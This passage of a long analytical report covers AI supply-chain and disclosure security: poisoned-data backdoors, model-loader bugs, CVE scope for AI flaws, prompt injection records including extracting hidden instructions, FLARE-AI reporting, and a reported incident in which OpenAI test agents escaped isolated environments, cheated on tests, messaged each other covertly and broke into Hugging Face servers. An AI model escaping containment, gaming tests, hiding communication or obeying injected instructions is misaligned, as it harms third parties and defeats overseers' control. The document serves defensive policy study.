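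A hash does not help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher collected it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

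The developer would sign such a model in good faith, and model-file scanners would miss it because they look for code, not odd behaviour. A provenance record is the only one of the five defences that helps, and only after someone has found the poisoning.

### A bug in the software that loads the model

Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a model file run an attacker's code. Skops is a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a toolkit for traditional machine learning. Before loading a file, Skops lists any unfamiliar components and prompts the user to approve them. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one part of a component's description and then acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and run something else.

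The researchers uploaded their test attacks to the hub, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Users may take such labels seriously. In the researchers' survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 39 said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable.

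The name of a setting can have a similar effect. On a scale of 1 to 10, the same people rated their comfort with loading a Keras model at 4.5 on average with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The survey was small and the researchers recruited partly through social media, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Keras and Skops both store a model's structure as JSON, which becomes dangerous when the loading program turns it back into working code. A format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, gives an attacker much less to exploit, so "safe format" should mean a format like that, not just any format that avoids pickle.

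Software updates fix known bugs, but people are slow to install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that some Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Tools that monitor a model's behaviour can help in the meantime. The tool presented in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* detected all 27 test attacks based on nine flaws in Keras and PyTorch, without any rules written for those flaws.

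Signatures help protect against bugs in the loader, because an attacker can exploit these bugs only by getting the user to load a malicious file. Someone who checks the signature first and loads models only from a few trusted developers is mostly safe, even from bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

### The defences compared

| Attack | Signature | Provenance record | Re-derivation | Safe format | Scanning |
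|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files altered after release | Yes | Yes, if signed and with file hashes | Yes, for quantized copies | Only against added code | Only for added code |
| Malicious author | Only if the user accepts no unknown signers | No | Only against false claims about the original | Yes, if the user also refuses custom code | Often |
| Re-registered account name | Yes, if the user knows the old signer | Only through its signature | Only against false claims about the original | Only against added code | Often, for added code |
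| Compromised publisher or build tool | Only if the attacker can't sign | Sometimes; helps investigators | Yes, if the public source is clean | No, if the tool itself is malicious | Sometimes |
| Poisoned training data | No | Afterwards, to find affected models | No | No | No |
| Bug in loading software | Only if the user accepts no unknown signers | No | No | Lowers the risk | Sometimes |

### What a signer's name is worth

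The main objection to relying on signatures comes from the malicious models on Hugging Face. If most attackers are uploading models they made themselves, they can validly sign those files, and signing solves only the less common problem of tampering with someone else's model.

Supporters reply that a verified identity makes such authors traceable and lets users set rules about whose models they will load. Traceability is the weaker argument, because an attacker can open a new email account in minutes and use it for keyless signing. Investigators checking the public log would then find only a throwaway address. Loss of credibility, CoSAI's penalty for false claims, doesn't deter an attacker who has no credibility to lose.

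Rules about whose models to load are much more effective. A company that loaded models from only ten well-known developers would almost certainly have avoided all 41 of Ali and Case's malicious models, whatever their format. But it could apply the same rule to Hugging Face account names without using signatures. A signature adds protection when the account name is misleading because someone has broken into the hub, taken over the account or registered an abandoned name, so the value of signing depends largely on how often those things happen.

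It also depends on whether developers apply any rules. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. Other people had fine-tuned some of them into 419 new models, and 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face used them.

The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a hash or signature check. Any conditions in the code were for practical matters, such as which model to load or whether to download it again.

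The study probably overstates the danger. A scanner's flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and the flagged model that appeared most often in the code is a test file from Hugging Face. The official YOLO11 was also flagged, and harmless files from its model family make up most of Qin and colleagues' false alarms. The study also counted some Keras code as unsafe because the code didn't mention safe mode, although Keras turns safe mode on by default for its current format.

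The finding that checks are missing is more solid, but the researchers kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so a few careful projects would not have shown up. Their evidence shows that checking is not normal practice, though some projects may still do it.

Two figures would do most to settle the dispute. The first is the share of downloads that end with a verified signature. Hubs could estimate an upper bound by comparing downloads of a model's signature file with downloads of its weights. The second is how many incidents involved altered files or stolen or re-registered accounts, and how many involved authors' own uploads. Hugging Face is best placed to count these because it can see how old an account was when it uploaded a malicious model and whether the owner had reported a break-in.

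Incidents should be judged by how many people they affect as well as by how many there are. The most popular pickle model in Qin and colleagues' sample, from OpenAI, is downloaded 7.2 million times a month, or more than 160 times a minute. If someone altered that file, it would be downloaded more times in one minute than the fake Qwen2 model was in three days. Even if such attacks are very rare, they could justify signing the most popular models.

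## The case for giving CVE IDs to software and not to models

Nobody disputed that the Keras loading bugs belonged to Keras, but it is harder to assign blame when a particular prompt makes a chatbot reveal private data. A CVE record for that flaw could name either the chatbot's software or the model behind it. NVIDIA's AI red team argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that the record should name the software in nearly every case.

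Proponents argue that a CVE ID should help someone fix something. A model file is a set of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. The program determines who may send the model questions, how many they may send, and what happens to the answers. It also has version numbers and a maker who can release a patch. An ID for the model would usually only record that models are open to a well-known kind of attack, which would give security teams one more alert they couldn't act on.

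NVIDIA compares this with blind SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database query. The attacker types something that turns the query into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first letter of a password comes before N, and watches how the page responds. Five such questions are enough to identify a letter. The database answers every query correctly, and the website's developer has to make the fix.

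NVIDIA publishes models, so it benefits from a rule against giving them CVE IDs. But it also makes software for running models, and under this rule that software gets the IDs instead. Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran mentions in *No CVE, no problem?* that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVE IDs and patches.

### Two questions and five kinds of attack

To decide whether a flaw in a model meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability, with its "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", NVIDIA asks two questions:

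1. Has the model failed at its intended job, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

| Attack | Has the model failed? | Specific to this model? | What needs fixing, in NVIDIA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (copying a model by querying it) | No | No | The service's access limits, and how much detail it returns |
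| Leaked training data | No | No | The system around the model, for example by monitoring queries |
| Adversarial inputs, including jailbreaks | No | No | The application's checks on what goes in and comes out |
| Code that runs on loading | No | No | The framework or the file format |
| Deliberately poisoned weights | Yes | Yes | The weights, so an ID may be useful |

The argument works well for extraction. Suppose a service multiplies each input by a secret weight and adds a secret constant. An input of 0 returns 3 and an input of 1 returns 5, so the constant is 3 and the weight is 2. An attacker can therefore copy the whole model from two correct answers. Copying a large model takes far more queries and usually gives only an approximation, but the model still works as intended throughout.

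The argument also applies to code that runs when a model is loaded, where the remedy is a patched loader or a safer format. The malicious file would normally not get an ID, because the CVE Program's 2024 rules don't count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's argument is weaker for leaked training data. Any model may memorize some of its data, but which records it reveals depends on what its developer trained it on. If one release outputs patients' names and the next, retrained without those records, does not, there is an affected version and a fixed one, as with ordinary software. NVIDIA replies that the first model was behaving as expected. But the CVE definition doesn't depend on what the maker expected. It also covers behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and keeping patients' names private is surely such a policy.

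Adversarial inputs are the hardest case. One example is a stop sign altered so slightly that people still recognize it but a model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Others are jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, sometimes hidden in a web page or file, overrides the developer's instructions.

Application developers can limit the damage from prompt injection, but they can't fully prevent it the way they can prevent SQL injection. A website can send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model gets the developer's instructions and everybody else's text together, and often can't tell them apart.

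Under the CVE rules, when products are vulnerable because of something they use, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use it. Otherwise, a single ID covers the problem. A program that only summarizes public web pages can use an easily manipulated model securely, because the worst outcome is a bad summary. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can also send emails is much harder to secure, which suggests that the fault lies partly in the model. But a single ID for that fault would have to cover nearly every language model, and a security team would learn nothing new from it. This makes NVIDIA's second question a much better argument than its first.

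Vulnerabilities in models are also hard to count. Under the rules, CNAs give separate IDs to flaws that someone can fix independently. Thousands of differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same tendency in a model, and retraining may stop some, all or none of them, so nobody could say in advance how many IDs the model needs. In September 2026 the CVE Board, which runs the program, was preparing to make one vulnerability per ID compulsory instead of recommended, according to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

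### The working group's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been trying since 2024 to decide what in AI should get a CVE ID. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) records a Board member's warning in December 2024 that outside organizations might define the scope if the program didn't. The program's AI working group, which had 30 members at the time, prepared a survey on the question, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the Board's minutes for 22 January 2025.

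The group then drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It planned to review a first draft in May 2025 and presented a draft to the Board on 1 October. According to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files, and the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for precise guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

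No version appears to have been published as of December 2026. The program's public discussions of AI in 2026, including a July forum with more than 700 registrants, have mostly been about AI tools that find bugs in other software. The AI agenda item in the Board's minutes for 19 August concerns a pilot for researchers who use such tools.

According to Keller, the group's early thinking is that prompt injection cases that amount to evading detection would generally get no ID, while those with a familiar security effect, such as exposing personal data, could get one. If someone misspells a forbidden request and the model's filter misses it, that is evasion. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant send the user's files to a stranger, that has the same effect as an ordinary data leak.

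This follows an existing CVE rule that getting past a detector is normally not a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A filter advertised as blocking one named attack could therefore receive a CVE ID for missing it, while a product advertised only as having "robust safety" probably would not. The rule makes sense for antivirus programs, which nobody expects to catch everything, but for AI products it rewards vague claims.

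NVIDIA's worry about noise is reasonable, but until the playbook comes out, CNAs have only the general rules, which favor assigning IDs more than NVIDIA does. Under these rules, a CNA may not refuse an ID solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

### OpenAI's policy

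OpenAI assigns CVE IDs for its own products. In its policy of 20 November, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model output, which it asks people to report through separate channels. It will generally assign an ID for a flaw in software it distributes, but not for one on its own servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important, and someone must have found it outside OpenAI's normal internal security work.

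Since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, most flaws in it will get no ID under this policy, even if they are unrelated to jailbreaks. Keller's example is seven issues in ChatGPT that could have leaked personal data. The working group thought leaks of this kind could qualify for an ID.

The policy seems to conflict with the rule against refusing an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud. OpenAI could answer that it refuses because users have nothing to install. The word "generally" also allows exceptions. If the flaw is already public, a refusal triggers the CVE Program's usual review by a higher-level body.

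Unlike most vendors, OpenAI has written its position down. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reports but only 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. With most vendors, someone reporting a prompt injection can't know beforehand whether it will count as a vulnerability.

### How CVE records describe AI flaws

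The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue to the CVE list, classifies the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Its first AI entries came out in July 2024, according to Cisco, whose staff helped lead the CWE group on AI. One covers programs that use a model's output without checking it.

The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. This definition places the mistake in the product, as NVIDIA would, and according to a note in the entry, jailbreaks may belong to a different class. However, the entry also lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise, if the developer doesn't prepare the model for malicious inputs, so the application isn't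 the only possible source of the problem under CWE-1427.

In November 2026 one public database listed 29 CVE records under CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection. The full number of prompt injection records may be higher, because a CNA can file one under another class. The table shows four of the 29, with the first Keras flaw for comparison.

| Product | What an attacker can do | Fixed in version |
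|---|---|---|
| Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Run code when a user loads a model file | 3.9 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools (CVE-2026-78379) | Run Python code on the agent's machine | 0.8.5 |
| GitLab, a platform for software projects | Read the contents of a private issue | 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653) | Slip instructions into the prompt through a function that looks for documents | 2.53.0 |
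| OpsTree REMS (CVE-2026-126767) | Get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | None listed |

The Amazon record in the GCVE database is a nearly ideal example for NVIDIA's side. The product is a set of tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code, normally only after a person consents. Another runs several tools in a batch and passes settings to them. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to get the agent to call the Python tool through the batch tool with a setting that turns off the consent request. Amazon could fix the tools, and users only had to upgrade. A model that never followed malicious prompts would also have prevented the attack, but no such model is available.

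The GitLab record, republished by CIRCL (Luxembourg's computer incident response centre), is just as practical. It lists three ranges of affected versions, so an administrator can check whether a particular installation has the vulnerability.

Giving the CVE ID to software doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix the flaw. The OpsTree record covers a monitoring product in which any logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and show its instructions, which would help in planning further attacks. The security company VulnCheck assigned the ID and rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10. The record names an application, as NVIDIA recommends, but lists no fixed version, and developers of language models have not solved the problem of hiding instructions from a determined user.

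### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents worked in an actor-critic arrangement, in which one proposes an answer and another criticizes it. They sorted the records into three groups: those unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the software supply chain for AI, and flaws that allow adversarial attacks on AI. They then matched the third group to NIST's 2025 list of attack types.

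Roughly 2,000 of the records (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of all records) were supply chain flaws, and about 670 (0.52%) were adversarial. Most of the adversarial disclosures are recent, and their number began to rise in 2024.

The two-to-one split only weakly supports the working group's view that most problems are in the surrounding software. If CNAs already refuse IDs for flaws in models, those flaws never reach the list, however common they are. Maugeri draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, that current disclosure practice misses many adversarial threats.

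The smaller figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the agents. If they wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, that would add 630 records, almost as many as the whole group contains. A recount would probably still show that AI accounts for a small share of CVE records and that ordinary software flaws make up most of that share.

### Fixed flaws in hosted models

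Critics object that users of a hosted model get no public record when the company fixes a flaw on its servers. NVIDIA's argument doesn't rule out such a record, because a hosted chatbot is an application and could have a CVE ID like any other. Policies such as OpenAI's exclude hosted services. The best defence of this exclusion is that a CVE ID exists to get people to act, and users of a hosted service have nothing to install.

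Users may still have to act after a company fixes a flaw in its service, though. Suppose that for three weeks in March, a flaw let strangers read documents that a law firm had uploaded to a chatbot. After the company fixes it, the law firm still needs to find out which documents were exposed and perhaps tell its clients. In September 2026, while discussing records that bundle several flaws, the CVE Board noted that information about the fix may not be enough when users have to investigate or respond.

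Other companies have shown that such records are possible. Microsoft began issuing "no action" CVE IDs in June 2024 for cloud flaws that require nothing from users, and Google announced the same practice later that year. The CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Hosted models often change without a new version number, but a record can identify the affected product by dates instead.

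The objection is right about flaws that exposed customers' data, and OpenAI could meet it without giving an ID to any model. It is weaker for flaws that the company fixed before anyone could have used them, because recording those would mostly add to the volume of CVE records. The CVE rules recommend disclosing flaws that could cause significant harm but don't require it, so they can't stop a company from fixing one quietly.

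### Backdoored weights

NVIDIA concedes that poisoned weights may merit a CVE ID because they are a specific file that people can track. The CVE rules also allow this, since a product modified to be malicious may count as a vulnerability. NVIDIA adds that provenance records and authenticity checks are often a better remedy. It gives no example of an ID for a backdoored model.

Those checks can't replace a recall notice. If a developer unknowingly signs a poisoned model, the signature remains valid after someone discovers the backdoor. A hub can delete the model, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. A company's scanner compares its installed software packages with the CVE list and raises an alert if it finds a match, but there is no agreed equivalent for models.

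A CVE record for a model could work roughly like this. Suppose that helpdesk-7b, the model trained on the poisoned forum posts, had been public, and that its maker had retrained it without those posts and published release 2. The CVE record would list release 1 as affected, give the hash of its weights in the description, and name release 2 as the fix. A company with an ML-BOM for each of its models would then be able to search them for the hash and find out that it is running release 1.

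But the search would miss the 4-bit copy, which has a different hash. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code should share one ID, and it seems natural to treat shared weights the same way. Someone would still have to find the copies, though, and test whether the backdoor survived in each one. Most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and fine-tuning may have weakened or removed the backdoor.

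Getting a fix to users can also be harder for a model than for a program. A patch for a program may be a few megabytes and often installs itself. Repairing a model can mean training it again, after which every user has to download many gigabytes and check that the new version still works for them. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) saw a further difficulty for coordinated disclosure, because the embargo has no natural end if nobody can patch the flaw in a model.

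Some people reject IDs for models altogether. CISA once suggested that AI engineers adopt something like the CVE system for vulnerabilities in models. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this "a pretty bad recommendation", partly because AI systems don't always respond to the same input in the same way. That is a poor reason for excluding backdoors. The backdoor that Anthropic and its partners planted with 250 documents responded to a particular phrase, which anyone with the model could test. Many ordinary bugs also appear only some of the time and still get CVE IDs.

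Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* takes the opposite view and proposes making new standards for AI vulnerabilities part of established systems such as the CVE Program. This would require little change for backdoored weights, because the rules already permit an ID and even NVIDIA accepts that one may be useful. The program would mainly have to specify how records identify a model release and its quantized and fine-tuned copies, which the working group could do in its playbook.

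## The case for reporting every kind of AI flaw

Even if backdoored models got CVE IDs, many other AI failures still wouldn't. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice hasn't leaked data, corrupted a file or gone offline, so the failure doesn't fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability. Many researchers want people to be able to report such failures along with security bugs, and want the reports to reach every company whose models have the same problem.

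Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out this position in *FLARE-AI* and present a reporting system based on it. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE definition has similar wording but covers only security.

AI flaws also tend to affect several companies at once. In 2023 Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson found strings of text that got open models to comply with forbidden requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although the researchers had no access to either model's weights. If someone reports an attack like this only to OpenAI, Google may never hear of it.

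These arguments are compatible with NVIDIA's argument that CVE IDs belong to software, because a person could accept that rule for the CVE catalogue and still want somewhere to report all other flaws. An NVIDIA employee was among the experts who advised on FLARE-AI. The two sides disagree mainly about jailbreaks.

### How the idea developed

In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which extends coordinated vulnerability disclosure to failures of any kind. Such failures are hard to judge because most models have no precise specification. A program that crashes clearly has a bug, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss a war may be flawed or may be following a policy. Under the proposal, developers would publish a detailed account of what a model is for, and people would judge reports against it.

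Hundreds of people tried this at that year's DEF CON, a hackers' conference. They received a detailed description of a model's intended use and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues take the event as proof that structured reporting by outsiders is feasible at scale. But the participants relied on a description written for the event, and most publishers on Hugging Face don't list their models' limitations.

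A paper by Longpre and other researchers followed in March 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the paper proposed a standard flaw report, legal wording to protect good-faith researchers, rewards for finding flaws, and a central organization to sort reports and pass them on.

CERT/CC had meanwhile been handling AI vulnerabilities, and its staff published an account of what they had learned in 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite that account as a sign that established coordinators have begun to handle AI cases. But AI researchers rarely use these coordinators, and many of those consulted had never heard of the reporting channels open to them.

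### Twelve places to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems, using versions from between July 2025 and January 2026.

| System | What people report there | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward program | Vulnerabilities in Google's AI products | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
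| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Output that breaks OpenAI's policies | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any product | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures and vulnerabilities in AI systems | 6 | 13–19 | No |
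| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | AI flaws, for a reward | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Incidents that news media have covered | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | AI incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Incidents, in a common format for governments | 7 | 29 | No |

The four company forms accept reports only about that company's systems, and three of them accept only vulnerabilities. The public databases accept a much wider range of reports, but the people who run them can't retrain a model. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

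Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. The last figure overstates how much sharing happens. It includes three of the company forms, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers tell competitors about flaws, even when the same attack would probably work on the competitors' models.

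A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the OECD's has 29 fields and covers 21. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and in which country. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

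Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software. One of their supporting figures is badly out of date. Citing sources from 2020 and 2023, they write that the CVE list contains only two records related to machine learning, but Maugeri found about 2,000 related to AI. Most of those describe ordinary software flaws, so correcting the figure would do little to weaken the complaint about how other kinds of AI flaws are reported.

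### One form for all recipients

The team that designed FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The largest group was 14 academics, while nine experts worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and four worked for CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had found.

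The people who find flaws wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports wanted detail. The compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers. The form has eight steps, which work roughly as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the submission, because merely possessing such evidence can be a crime. The form then directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
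2. The reporter names the affected system and can leave contact details.
3. Further questions cover the flaw itself, its effects, how to reproduce it and any plans to publish it.
4. In the final step, the reporter downloads a file that other organizations' software can read, and chooses who should receive it. The form preselects the developer of each model named, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened.

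The first two answers sort reports into four types. Dangerous medical advice that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and that no attacker would exploit, is a hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has misused yet counts as a vulnerability, though the CVE Program defines that term more narrowly.

At CERT/CC, reports go into VINCE, the platform its staff already use for software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team review each one. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they then arrange disclosure with the affected companies if the report warrants it, and they can issue CVE IDs and public notices. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says that someone who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other vendors' products have it too. This checking may be the most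 useful part of the scheme, because a form can send a report to many companies, but someone has to work out which ones are affected.

FLARE-AI went online as a demo on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it could then deliver reports directly to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file. As of December 2026, there is no public count of the reports filed or of the flaws developers fixed as a result. The survey is good evidence that the present arrangements are bad, but there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI improves on them.

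### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both ordinary vulnerabilities and a kind of failure that CVE records don't cover. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

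The software flaws went through the usual channels. OpenAI (2026) reported the flaws in a third-party package server to the server's maker, and Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities in its own systems.

OpenAI knew whom to tell about a vulnerability in a package server, but there was no established way to alert other developers to the agents' pattern of misbehaviour so that they could look for it in their own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to cheating on tests, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, and unauthorized communication between agents. Other developers may be training models with the same habits. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

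### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. On 4 August it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped draft the proposal.

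Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report:

- an AI system that accesses or exploits somebody else's system without permission
- a breach of confidential information
- an AI system that keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission
- certain near misses

Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it held. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain an incident but would not excuse the company from reporting it. This rule would cover cases like Anthropic's.

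Cybersecurity Dive also reports a deadline for telling customers about exposed data. OpenAI isn't a member, but its conduct in July gives an idea of how hard the deadlines would be to meet. The table uses an assumed start date of 20 July, when OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

| Duty under the draft | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organizations | As soon as possible | Notified Hugging Face by 21 July |
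| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Reported no effect on its customers' data |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | No equivalent, but published an account on 21 July |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | 21 July |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | Published a technical report on 26 August |

So the deadlines are realistic, at least for a large company that has recognized an incident, but the bigger problem came earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and agents reached the internet on 26 May. A team there noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed.

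A near-miss report in June could have been the most useful one, because it might have led other developers to check their own tests before anyone broke into Hugging Face. SAFE would have received it only if someone at OpenAI had understood what the team had seen and the event had counted as one of the "certain" near misses.

The alliance compares SAFE with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA extends the comparison by likening the software around an agent to a flight recorder. The comparison leaves out an important incentive. US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA, but Axios notes that SAFE has no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. (The flight recorders are also somebody else's job, since accident investigators read them, not NASA's reporting staff.)

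Another NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That isn't surprising, because the companies with the most to report have stayed out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined when the proposal came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

SAFE was also only a draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on it and describes it as the start of a discussion. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments in September. As of December 2026, no final version or first set of findings appears to be public.

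### Four reports compared

To see how the two positions differ in practice, suppose four people each find and report a flaw: the Keras bug that let a model file run code, a prompt injection in an email assistant, a jailbreak that works on six companies' models, and the backdoor that the poisoned forum posts created in helpdesk-7b.

| Flaw | If CVE IDs go mainly to software | If people report every flaw through FLARE-AI | Who fixes it |
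|---|---|---|---|
| Keras loading bug | Google receives it and assigns a CVE ID | Google and CERT/CC receive it; same CVE ID | The Keras maintainers, with a patch |
| Prompt injection in one product | The assistant's maker receives it; CVE ID for the assistant | The model's developer and CERT/CC may also receive it; same CVE ID | The assistant's maker limits the damage; the model's developer can make attacks less likely to succeed |
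| Jailbreak on six models | Whichever developers the finder contacts; no CVE ID | All six developers and CERT/CC receive it; probably no CVE ID, but a flaw database could number it | Each developer, and only partly |
| Backdoored weights | The model's publisher and the hub receive it; CVE ID possible | CERT/CC also receives it and can look for affected copies; CVE ID possible | The publisher retrains; users replace their copies |

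FLARE-AI adds almost nothing for the Keras bug, because the finder already knew whom to contact and Google had a process for handling the report. The extra copy to CERT/CC might help if the first recipient refused to act, as Google's team did with the second Keras flaw.

The prompt injection would get the same number either way, unless the assistant runs on its maker's servers and the maker has a policy like OpenAI's. The broader approach helps if the report also reaches the developer of the underlying model. An attack that works on one email assistant may work on others built on the same model, and the first assistant's maker has no particular reason to tell its rivals.

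For the backdoored weights, the two positions differ mainly in who looks for the quantized and fine-tuned copies. FLARE-AI can't yet do much to help find them. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data.

SAFE would normally receive none of the four, because it collects incidents and near misses, not flaws found through testing. If the email assistant actually sent confidential messages to a stranger, a member company would have to report that.

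Under the narrower approach, the jailbreak gets no shared ID number, and five of the six developers may hear of it only if the finder writes to them or posts it on social media, as many people do.

### Whether a common number would help with jailbreaks

A software patch usually fixes a vulnerability completely, while retraining a model may only make a jailbreak less likely to work. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts on a company's model. The company retrains the model, tries the jailbreak another 100 times and gets no successes. The jailbreak might still work 3% of the time. At that rate, a test of 100 attempts would produce no successes about once in 20 tests, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

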